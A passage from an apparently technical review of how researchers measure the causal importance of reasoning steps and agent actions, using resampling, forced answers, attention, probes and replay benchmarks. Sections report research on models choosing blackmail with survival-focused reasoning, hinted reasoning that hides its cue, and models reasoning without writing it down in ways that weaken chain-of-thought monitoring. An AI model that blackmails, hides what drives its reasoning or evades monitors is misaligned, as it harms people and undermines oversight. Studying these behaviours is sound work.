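About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with reasoning mode off, compared with about 0.5% with it on. A step counted as consequential if the changepoint method estimated that it changed the chance of the recorded answer by more than 10 percentage points. The relative difference was smaller per response, where the averages were about 1.3 consequential steps with the mode off and 0.8 with it on. The sets of problems also differed between the two modes.

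Harder problems had more consequential steps. With reasoning mode off, nearly every response to an AIME problem had at least one, but they were less common in responses to the easier benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500. On easy problems, the model reaches the same answer almost regardless of the steps it writes. With reasoning mode on, the smallest model's consequential steps on GSM8K mostly led toward wrong answers, as one would expect when the model would otherwise answer correctly and only a mistake can change the outcome.

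### Answers already likely at the first step

Du and colleagues also classified whole responses by how the chance of a correct answer changed from step to step. They counted the chance as high if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts were correct. In some responses it was high at every step. In others it was never high, climbed at some point, or rose and then fell.

The share of responses that were high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when reasoning mode was turned on, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest model and the largest. In both comparisons, nearly all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have been high, and recoveries partway through a response contributed little.

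The 61% probably overestimates the share for all responses. Du and colleagues dropped responses with more than 600 steps to save computation, which left 81% of those with reasoning mode on. The dropped responses were probably on harder problems. But even if none of them had been high throughout, the share would still have been about 49%, twice the figure without reasoning mode.

They conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins", but a high value at the first step only means that the model will probably reach the right answer after writing out its reasoning. It may still be unable to answer without writing out the steps, even if it can do them reliably. The finding shows that reasoning mode made success more predictable, possibly because the model reasons more reliably, including by correcting its own mistakes.

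With reasoning mode off, only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses were heading for the recorded wrong answer from the start, and about half reached it through one sudden jump. With the mode on, 12% were heading for it from the start, 59% reached it through a gradual climb, and 24% through a sudden one. A search for the single step where a long reasoning trace went wrong may therefore fail because no such step exists.

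### Where the two mathematics studies disagree

Both studies found that expressions of uncertainty are among the most influential steps, at least in correct responses. They disagree about several other categories.

| Kind of step | By sentence, average importance | By paragraph, share that was consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | among the highest | not among the leading kinds |
| Calculation | low | among the highest in correct responses with reasoning mode on |
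| Self-checking | fairly low | among the highest in correct responses with reasoning mode off |
| Final answer | lowest | highest in incorrect responses |

Different measures could explain part of this. Du and colleagues count the steps that pass a threshold, while Bogdan and colleagues average the importance of all sentences in a category. If every planning sentence changed the chance of an answer by 5 percentage points, planning could have a high average importance without any step passing the threshold. Calculations could have a low average but include some steps that pass it, if most were routine and a few contained decisive mistakes or corrections.

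The units of text differ as well. A paragraph might contain a plan to convert a number to decimal, followed by the conversion. The whole paragraph could be labeled "calculation" even if the plan caused the effect.

The disagreement about final answers comes partly from the scoring. Du and colleagues scored agreement with the recorded answer. If a model fails to work out an answer and makes up a number at the end, the step that states the number raises that number's probability from nearly zero to nearly one. They think the model often made up numbers this way when reasoning mode was off. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences written after the answer had settled, which removed many statements of a final answer.

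Model size probably matters too. Du and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters for the reasoning-mode results, and it is more likely to make calculation errors than one with 14 billion. Calculation steps had the most influence on the easy GSM8K problems, while expressions of uncertainty had the most on the AIME. It is therefore too general to conclude that planning matters more than calculation. The evidence that expressions of doubt matter is stronger, because it comes from both studies despite their different methods.

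### An expert's opinion in the prompt

Du and colleagues tested whether a suggestion in the prompt makes the reasoning that follows less influential. They used 100 posts in which people asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong, and voters strongly agreed that they were. Qwen3-1.7B judged each case once from the original post and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

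At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue and 15% of responses with it. The model's answer matched the expert's in 37 cases without the cue and 95 with it.

The number of consequential steps fell by a similar amount in the 37 cases where the model gave the expert's verdict both with and without the cue, so the cue didn't have this effect only by changing the verdict. Without the cue, the model often reached that verdict through a consequential step. Shorter reasoning can't explain such a large drop either, because responses averaged 19 steps without the cue and 16 with it. The number of consequential steps hardly changed in the five cases where the model's verdict didn't follow the cue, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

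The experiment gives good evidence that the cue largely determined the verdict before the model began to reason. A common test of whether reasoning is honest is to check whether it mentions such a cue. Resampling adds a check on whether any step affects the verdict, since a response can mention the expert and still contain no step that does.

The model may have used its own reasoning even if no particular sentence has an advantage, because every rollout could repeat the expert's view and then rely on that repetition. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of question.

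### Self-preservation and blackmail

Models in the blackmail scenario often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival". Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences cause the blackmail in four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Keeping their content out of the whole trace had very little effect on the outcome, and inserting more of them hardly changed the blackmail rate.

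The importance values have the problems with bias and selection described earlier, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The insertion result supports the same conclusion without relying on them. The labelling also supports it, because Macar and colleagues counted a plan that emphasised survival as a self-preservation sentence, which should have made that category look more influential.

The null result supports only the conclusion that writing these sentences does little to change what the model does next. It doesn't show that the threat of being wiped has no effect on its behavior, because the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt in every rollout, and the model can respond to them whether or not it writes about survival. Testing the motive itself would require changing the prompt, for example by removing the planned wipe while leaving the affair in place.

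Macar and colleagues describe the sentences as after-the-fact rationalisations, but the data are equally consistent with the sentences stating real reasons that would have influenced the model even if unwritten. A person who says "I'm hungry" before going to the kitchen would probably have gone without saying it, and the hunger is still the reason. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't definitive and that a model's internal processes may differ from its text. They still consider it informative because they expect a model to write down its goals when a situation is too complex to work through internally.

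### Reasoning copied from hinted questions

A hint can change a model's answer even if the reasoning never mentions it. To study how this happens, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they found one response that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

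They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the hinted reasoning and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If the hint worked only by being in the prompt, the copied text should make no difference.

The copied text made the suggested answer more likely, and this likelihood usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one particular sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that these biases accumulate. Consistent with this, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

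The experiment clearly shows that the text can carry the bias without the hint. How much of the rise comes from the hint is less clear, because the researchers chose responses that ended in the suggested answer. When responses are chosen by their final answer, the chance of that answer tends to rise as the text proceeds, even without a hint. Copying reasoning from unhinted responses that reached the same wrong answers would show how large that rise is.

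The gradual shape of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. If most of these responses contained one obviously false claim, the chance should jump at that claim instead of rising gradually. A monitor that searches a response for a single lie could therefore miss this kind of influence. The drop in "Wait" is also good evidence because it comes from comparing responses to the same questions with and without the hint.

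### Sentences that affect an interview decision

For the résumé study, Macar and colleagues used eight résumés for a mid-level IT job, each shown under four names that suggested different combinations of gender and ethnicity. The average rate of "yes" decisions was 46%. The estimates below are averages over groups of similar sentences.

Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the most consistent effect. They were among the most favourable sentences for all eight résumés, raising the chance of a "yes" by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences lead the model to apply a lower standard because the decision is only about an interview. For one résumé, mentioning that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance of a "yes" by 5.9 percentage points.

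Many of the smaller effects may be noise. For a group of 2,000 sentences, with one rollout before and one after each, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith", where a neutral name replaces the real one, gives the model no new information, but its estimated effect ranged from −2.6 to +1.5 points. An effect of 1 or 2 points for another sentence on a single résumé is therefore weak evidence of a real influence.

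Macar and colleagues report that calling a candidate overqualified encouraged rejection, but their results are mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of acceptance by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. These differences are small enough to be noise, or the word "maybe" may lead the model to reconsider the objection.

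The study shows why correlation is a poor guide to influence. Responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the outcome because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

Macar and colleagues then compared Black female candidates with White male candidates. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for the Black female candidates, and a sentence's effect on the decision had a correlation of 0.25 with the difference in its frequency between the two groups. The correlation suggests that the names influenced the decision partly by changing which points the model raised, even if none of those points mentioned gender or ethnicity.

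A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions to which sentences appeared. This is weaker evidence about the reasons for the decision because the regression didn't use resampling, and a sentence that only announces the decision would also appear to explain it. The combined effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

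All of these experiments measure the influence of written text, but models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

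According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models in the test could only solve problems estimated to take those students up to about 6 minutes. The trend will probably continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better text prediction in the underlying model and to some changes in architecture.

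A step's advantage is still correct when the model does some of its reasoning without writing it down. The model repeats this unwritten reasoning in every rollout, so the prefix values already include its effect. If the model can work out the answer from the problem alone, every value will be close to 1 and every advantage close to zero. These advantages correctly show that the written steps made little or no difference, but they don't show how the model found the answer.

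A high value at the first step is hard to interpret because the model may have already solved the problem internally, or it may be about to solve it reliably in writing. Asking the model to answer immediately can distinguish these cases. If it is right 90% of the time with reasoning and 88% without, it hardly needs the text. If it is right only 10% of the time without reasoning, most of its accuracy depends on the text, even if no single step has a large advantage.

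Selecting problems with success rates of 25% to 75% doesn't remove this difficulty. Success still depends on the random draws, but it may depend only on those made when the model states its answer. A model could internally represent two possible answers, write several pages that favour neither, and then sample one. The final sentence would then have a large advantage and the rest almost none.

The blackmail result is also harder to extend to newer models. Macar and colleagues argue that a model would have to write down its goals in a complex situation, but this argument weakens as models do more of their reasoning internally. In AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Resampling can't measure the influence of a consideration that never appears in the text, so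 a model's decision may have a specific cause even when no step in the trace affects it.

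## Agreement with cheaper measures of importance

Resampling 20 traces of 144 sentences each, with 100 rollouts per sentence, takes about 290,000 rollouts. Researchers have therefore tried measures that need only a short answer from each prefix, or no new text at all. These often rank steps differently from resampling, either because they get a step's effect wrong or because they correctly measure a different effect.

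### Forcing an immediate answer

Bogdan and colleagues tested the common shortcut of interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once. They added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", had the model complete them 100 times, and calculated the divergence between the answers just before and just after each sentence. Each completion takes a few tokens, compared with about 2,100 for a rollout from the middle of an average trace.

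Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, but under resampling they ranked below plans and expressions of doubt. In the base-16 problem, sentence 13, where the model plans to convert the number to decimal, stands out under resampling. It doesn't stand out with forced answers because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. The model finds the decimal value in sentence 32 and the correct answer in sentence 41.

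Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem before it states a plan and a 95% chance afterwards, because it nearly always does the calculation the plan calls for correctly. If it has to answer immediately, it is right 5% of the time before and after stating the plan, and 95% of the time after doing the calculation. The plan then has an advantage of 0.55 but no effect on forced-answer accuracy, while the calculation has an advantage of zero but raises forced-answer accuracy by 0.90.

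Both results are correct, because forced answers show when the text contains enough for the model to answer, while advantages show when the eventual answer became likely. If a model always solves a problem but only by writing out the steps, the advantages add up to zero, while the changes in forced accuracy add up to nearly 1. Forced answers can therefore reveal steps that the model needs but was certain to write, which resampling can't do.

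### Changing the numbers in a step

The score that Zhao and colleagues use also relies on immediate answers. They change the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the original answer shifts, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. The score is the average of the two shifts. If altering a self-check shifts the probability by 0.02 when the earlier steps are intact and by 0.40 when they contain errors, its score is 0.21.

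Most steps score very low. For a model with 7 billion parameters on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps at or below 0.005 "decorative". On a set of competition problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those from the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

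"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. A model may ignore an altered number because it can work out the right one from the problem. An early step may also score low because the model is still far from an answer, and later steps did score higher on average. Changing numbers also can't test a plan that has no numbers in it.

The score does identify steps the model can answer without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on its own shortened reasoning. Its average output on the competition problems fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although they describe this as a 66% reduction. Its accuracy stayed at 88%.

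A step can score high on such measures and still be wrong. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) scores spans of text by how much the probability of the answer drops without them. Across 13,737 spans, average importance was only 6% higher in incorrect solutions than in correct ones. A wrong step can also have high self-advantage, since a mistake that leads to the recorded answer counts as important.

### Attention between sentences

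A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that take in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Bogdan and colleagues looked for what they call *receiver heads*, which concentrate their weight on a few earlier sentences. They averaged the weights between each pair of sentences and ignored pairs fewer than four sentences apart, since nearby text gets high weights anyway.

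The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, usually plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and attended little to calculations. A sentence's score from the 64 most concentrated heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the size of its effects on later sentences, as estimated by resampling. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is consistent but weak.

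Attention weights don't measure what would change if the model couldn't read a sentence. Self-checks, for example, received a lot of attention but had fairly low counterfactual importance for the answer. Position also affects the scores, because a sentence late in a trace shares attention with more earlier sentences.

Disabling heads gives some causal evidence. The model normally solved 64% of a set of problems. Accuracy fell to 28% when the researchers disabled the 512 of its 1,920 heads whose attention was most concentrated on particular sentences (receiver heads), and to 37% when they disabled 512 other heads, mostly chosen at random from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled instead of 512, the gap was only 4 points. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most determine the answer.

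Bogdan and colleagues also tested sentences directly by blocking all attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much the model's probabilities for each later token in the recorded text changed. This requires only one *forward pass* (a single run of the model over existing text) per sentence.

The effects measured by blocking attention had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Agreement should be better at short range, because blocking attention measures a direct effect and fewer steps come between nearby sentences. If both measures also tend to decline with distance, that alone would produce some correlation.

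Noise in the resampling estimates lowers the correlation too. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a sentence-to-sentence effect can reach 0.07. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.05, even a perfect measure of them would correlate with the estimates at only about 0.58. A correlation of 0.20 is still low compared with 0.58. Blocking attention may also cause errors, because in normal use the model never processes a text containing a sentence it can't attend to.

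The method is most useful for tracing how one recorded sentence depends on another. In the base-16 problem, it linked sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, to sentence 46, which decides to check that value, and sentence 59, which confirms it. Resampling is less suited to this because many rollouts never contain those sentences.

### AttriCoT's local causal model

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method called AttriCoT for finding which parts of a recorded text influenced which later parts. They divide the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and remove one unit at a time. A forward pass over what remains gives the probability of every later unit as originally worded. They then fit a linear equation for each unit t:

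average log probability of unit t = constant + Σ (coefficient of unit i × presence of unit i)

The sum covers all units before t. Presence is 1 if unit i is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and the coefficient is the influence of unit i on unit t. Suppose removing "The radius is 5" lowers the average log probability of a later sentence, "The area is 25π", from −0.2 to −1.2. The coefficient is then 1.0, and the typical token probability in that sentence falls from about 0.82 to 0.30.

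Wei and colleagues describe the set of equations as a structural causal model. But if only one unit is removed at a time and large coefficients are not penalized, each coefficient is the log probability with the unit minus the log probability without it. The equations add something beyond these differences only when the data include texts with several units missing. A version that also removed random pairs was usually slightly better but took twice the computation.

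The method takes little compute. For a response of 144 sentences to a prompt of 5 sentences, it measures the influence of every unit on every later one with 149 forward passes, plus one for the original text.

Wei and colleagues object that resampling takes much more compute and that it is less local, because it describes a distribution of possible texts when a user may want an explanation of the text on the screen. They are clearly right about compute but only partly right about locality, because resampling keeps the recorded text up to the step and varies only what follows.

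Measuring a step's total effect requires letting the later text vary. If someone deletes the plan in sentence 13 but keeps the conversion after it, the model can still get the answer from the conversion, so AttriCoT would probably find that the plan has little influence on the final answer. But without the plan, the model might never have written the conversion. AttriCoT could detect the plan's influence on the next few sentences, but its coefficients can't be combined into a total effect because they measure only how likely the recorded wording is, not what the model would write instead or what answer that would lead to.

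Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with other methods by removing up to 20% of the units, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measuring how far the log probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method, depending on the model. It scored far higher than language models that ranked the units by reading them.

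This test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT also calculates its scores by removing units and measuring log probability. The test is good evidence about direct effects on the recorded text. Wei and colleagues didn't compare their rankings with resampling, so we don't know how often the two agree.

### Predicting importance from the text

A model that could predict advantages by reading the text would avoid the need for rollouts. Du and colleagues tested this with *judges*, which are ordinary language models given instructions, and *critics*, which they trained on advantages or values from rollouts.

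Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be about 98% accurate. Du and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision–recall curve. The judge ranks all the steps by importance, and the researcher goes down the list. At each step, precision is the share of steps covered that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision at the points where the list reaches a consequential step.

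For example, suppose 2 of 100 steps are consequential and a judge ranks them 1st and 10th. Precision is 1 at the first of these ranks and 2/10 at the second, so the score is about 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of many steps scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from noisy rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated the highest realistic score, the *noise ceiling*, by splitting the rollouts from each prefix in half. They ranked steps by the advantages from one half and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. The ceiling was about 0.6.

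The table gives results for the smallest model's responses with reasoning mode off, on new problems from the benchmarks used to train the critics. The judges' score combines correct and incorrect responses.

| Predictor | Responses | PR-AUC | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | all | 0.065 | about 0.6 |
| Critics | incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Critics | correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

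Larger judges did better when they rated a step's advantage directly. When the judges instead estimated the probability of the final answer at successive prefixes, and the researchers subtracted the estimates, judges of every size did no better than chance. Most advantages are close to zero, so small errors in the two estimates probably outweighed the true difference.

Training helped much more on incorrect responses than on correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a correct answer. They also point out that many consequential steps in incorrect responses only state an invented final answer, which is easy to spot. Larger critics did little better than small ones.

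Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. This is true for a reader who can't run the model. The prefix and the model together determine every importance value exactly, so the text lacks information about how the model would continue from each prefix.

### Predicting importance from internal activations

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads each token, might contain that information. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, published in April 2026, researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input, to identify important steps. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because the test used equal numbers of important and unimportant steps.

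These results seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues because that study defines importance differently. It counts a step as important if removing it stops the model from giving the correct answer immediately. The researchers took correct solutions to problems that the model could rarely answer without reasoning. They removed as many steps as they could while keeping at least four of five forced answers correct and the remaining text fairly probable for the model. They counted the remaining steps, between 18% and 31% of those examined, as important.

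The probes show that activations contain information about which steps support the answer, but they don't show that activations predict advantages, because a step can be hard to remove without having a large advantage. A routine calculation can be impossible to remove and still have an advantage of zero if the model was certain to write it. The reverse is also possible, since a plan with a large advantage can be easy to remove once the model has written the calculation it led to.

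The test was also easier because the researchers left out steps of intermediate importance and balanced the two classes. If instead only 2% of steps were important and a probe classified 80% of each kind correctly, more than 90% of the steps it flagged would be unimportant. Gemini also had no training on the labels. A small text model that was trained on them and could read the earlier steps scored between Gemini and the probes.

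The probes were still 75% to 83% accurate when the researchers tried removing steps in random order instead of using the model's internal gradients to choose them, so the use of gradients doesn't explain the probes' success. Probes also worked about as well with activations from a different model that read the same text, which suggests that they detect something about the structure of the solution more than something particular to one model. Training probes on advantages from rollouts would test whether activations also reveal what a model was likely to do next.

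### Which disagreements are errors

The measures treat the text after a step differently, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Measure | What happens to later steps | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | The model rewrites them | The eventual answer |
| Forced answer | The model skips them | An immediate answer |
| Changed numbers | The model skips them | The probability of the original answer |
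| Blocked attention | They stay as recorded | The probabilities of later tokens |
| AttriCoT | They stay as recorded | The probability of each later unit |
| Removability | Some stay as recorded | An immediate correct answer |

Forced answers and resampling disagree about plans and calculations because they define importance differently, so more rollouts wouldn't remove the disagreement. The low scores of judges and critics reflect real errors, because these models are meant to predict the advantage itself and the ceiling already allows for noise in the labels.

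Attention suppression falls in between. Its low correlation with resampling could come from the difference between direct and total effects, from noise, or from how blocking a sentence affects the model. A researcher could separate these by replacing one sentence with alternatives the model might have written, keeping the later steps as recorded, and measuring how the probabilities of those steps change. This would also measure a direct effect, so any disagreement with attention suppression beyond noise would come from how each method changes the sentence. The same comparison would be a fairer test of AttriCoT.

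### Choosing which steps to resample

A measure that takes little compute can be useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as it is only used to choose which steps to resample. For single tokens, the model's probabilities are enough to rule out many positions. A step's advantage is its leave-one-out effect multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the step's probability. That effect is at most 1 in either direction, so the advantage is at most 1 − p. A researcher looking for advantages of at least 0.10 can skip every token that had a probability above 0.90 under the original sampling settings.

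This bound rarely helps with sentences. If each token in a 29-token sentence has a probability of 0.97, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.41, so its advantage could be as large as 0.59.

Low probability is a weaker guide to a token's importance than high probability. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence in its next tokens to choose where in a text to sample new continuations, then takes a majority vote on the answer. This may be a good way to find varied solutions, but a researcher still needs rollouts to find out which uncertain tokens matter, because a model can give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when the choice has no effect on the answer.

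Critics can find a few strong examples in incorrect responses. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential, about as many as the noise in the labels allows. In a collection of 20,000 steps, a critic would flag 100, of which 55 to 60 would be consequential. But if 2% of all steps are consequential, or 400 steps, the critic would miss about 85% of those 400. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% of the flagged steps were consequential. Training a critic also requires a large set of rollouts, so it makes sense only for someone who plans to study many more traces from the same model.

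When a researcher uses a critic to choose which steps to resample, the choice doesn't depend on the new rollouts, so the estimated effects of those steps aren't inflated as they are when the researcher picks the largest of many noisy advantages. The chosen steps are still unrepresentative of the whole trace. To estimate how common consequential steps are, the researcher should also resample a random selection of the steps that weren't chosen, and weight those results by how many steps they represent.

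## Replaying agent runs with tools

Restarting an agent's run requires restoring its environment as well as its text, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A tool may also return a different result the second time. The outcome often comes dozens of steps later, after many more random draws, which makes the effect of a single action harder to detect.

### Restoring the environment

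*Belayer* (2026), a system that recovers agents after crashes during training, distinguishes between the files in an agent's container, the programs running there, and external systems. A researcher can restore the files and programs by loading a saved copy (a snapshot) or by repeating all the recorded actions from a clean start. Repeating actions from a partly changed state is unsafe because many have a further effect the second time. For example, repeating a refund may pay the customer twice.

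External services rarely let users restore an earlier state. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, records how to undo each remote change and does so when it rolls back a run. This could work for a calendar entry, but not for an email that the recipient has already read. Experiments with actions that cannot be undone need a simulated service.

A replay has to restore the agent's context and environment to the same point. *AgentRewind* (2026), which lets agents return to earlier points in a run, restores both together. It reuses the logged model outputs and tool results because generating them again could change the prefix.

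A snapshot can omit part of a run's state even when all copies restored from it behave identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored snapshots from 24 points, starting each copy with the original run's random seed. Five copies of the same snapshot always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5% and at 20 when it was 20%.

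The snapshots didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position as well, every restored run matched the original.

Tool failures that differ between rollouts don't necessarily bias an advantage estimate, because the prefix value is an average over all the ways the tools might behave. Repeating the same failures in every rollout is a more serious problem. If 50 rollouts all encounter the same sequence of failures, their average reflects only that sequence, and the usual standard error is too small. To estimate a prefix value, researchers should give each rollout its own random numbers. They need to reuse the recorded run's numbers only if they want to know what would have happened in that run.

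Checking only the final result would have missed the mismatch, because the program retried each tool until it worked, so it always finished with the same score. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a *replay certificate* showing how often restored runs match an unedited reference run. In a second environment, they copied saved database files back into place, but this had no effect because the software was still using the databases in its memory. The software gave no error message, and they noticed the problem only by comparing the restored contents with the originals.

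Random mismatches in tool outputs mostly add noise. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, deliberately replaced some tool outputs with others recorded in repeated runs. The trained agents' performance declined only gradually, and averaging two replays recovered about half a percentage point. But averaging more replays can't remove a systematic difference, such as a search engine that now returns newer pages in every rollout.

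### Redrawing, forcing and altering

A researcher can let the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, or alter the observation the agent reads. Shah's replay software supports all three, and can also change the agent's policy or other parts of the context.

Redrawing and forcing can give very different results at the same step. Suppose an agent issues the wrong refund 97% of the time and then always fails, but succeeds 80% of the time when it issues the correct refund. The value before the step is 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024, so the wrong refund has an advantage of only −0.024. Forcing the correct refund in its place raises the success rate by 80 percentage points, which is how much a developer could gain by preventing the mistake.

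Altering an observation tests whether the agent relied on the information in it. For example, a researcher might remove a policy document from a search result and see whether the agent still pays the right amount. When He and colleagues force an action, they run it and use the tool's real output. An invented output would be a second intervention, so the result would no longer measure the effect of the action alone.

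An edited record can also contradict the environment. If an agent deleted a file and the researcher removes the deletion from the record, the agent will continue as if the file still existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such an edit measures only the effect of what the agent reads, because the file is still missing. To measure the effect of the missing file as well, the researcher has to restore the run to a point before the deletion.

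Damage left by earlier steps can greatly affect later ones. In a test called ChainSWE, coding agents worked through several bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier fixes.

### Repairs measured against a placebo

In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis use forced actions to test how well language models diagnose failures. A model reads the record of a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, verifies the restoration and executes the replacement, and then the original agent continues on its own. The diagnosing model can't give the agent instructions, because the software deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement. A program checks the final state of the simulated shop, including whether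 every refund is correct to the cent.

The score is called *causal repair*. For a prefix s, it is the difference between two values:

causal repair = Q(s, replacement action) − Q(s, original action)

Each value comes from five continuations. The second value is from the placebo replay, and subtracting it removes the successes the agent would have had just by trying again.

To collect failed runs, Canale and Soulis had small models attempt tasks such as working out compensation for late deliveries. They kept a failed run only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step five times and discarded the run if more than one replay succeeded. This left 62 failed runs of 33 to 152 steps each.

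Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 models, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the experiment doesn't show which model is best. Reasoning settings also affected the scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when allowed to reason for longer.

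The placebo, repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, led to success 27.7% of the time. A random step often comes before the decisive mistake, which probably gives the agent another chance to avoid it. A method that picked steps at random and changed nothing would therefore appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures without the placebo as a control, but it scored −0.6 points with it.

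Five continuations are too few to judge a single diagnosis. In one run, the agent failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded, compared with one of five placebo replays, which repeated the agent's original action at that step. At step 42, three of five placebo replays succeeded, but chance could easily explain the difference between one success and three. The average over 62 failures is much more reliable.

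The selection also limits what the scores mean, because the benchmark contains mistakes an agent makes repeatedly and excludes runs that failed through an unlucky draw, where a placebo would often succeed. One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts yielded only three repeated failures, and the placebo replays succeeded in 60% to 80% of tries. The stronger agent's failures seem to have depended more on luck, so a redraw would be the more informative test for them.

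### Why a repair point may differ from the cause

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Replacing one action can repair the run, either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by making it issue the right refund at step 40. The benchmark accepts either repair, although the failure began at step 5. A high score therefore identifies a step where changing one action could still make the run succeed, which may be long after the original mistake.

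The later repair also requires the diagnosing model to work out the correct refund, so the repair may succeed because that model is better at the task than the agent. The earlier repair only gives the agent information and leaves the agent to do the calculation. Late repairs were easy when the agent had left something out. In the 117 diagnoses where a model chose the last step by its own judgement, the replacement led to success 90% of the time. When the chosen step fell between the middle of a run and the three-quarter mark, the replacement led to success 29% of the time.

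A second experiment suggests that intervening close to the origin of a mistake can be less effective. Models watched 87 runs step by step without knowing which would fail, and each could replace one irreversible action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, but 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It usually intervened by making the agent read something, often early in the run, and the agent could still make the mistake later. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference.

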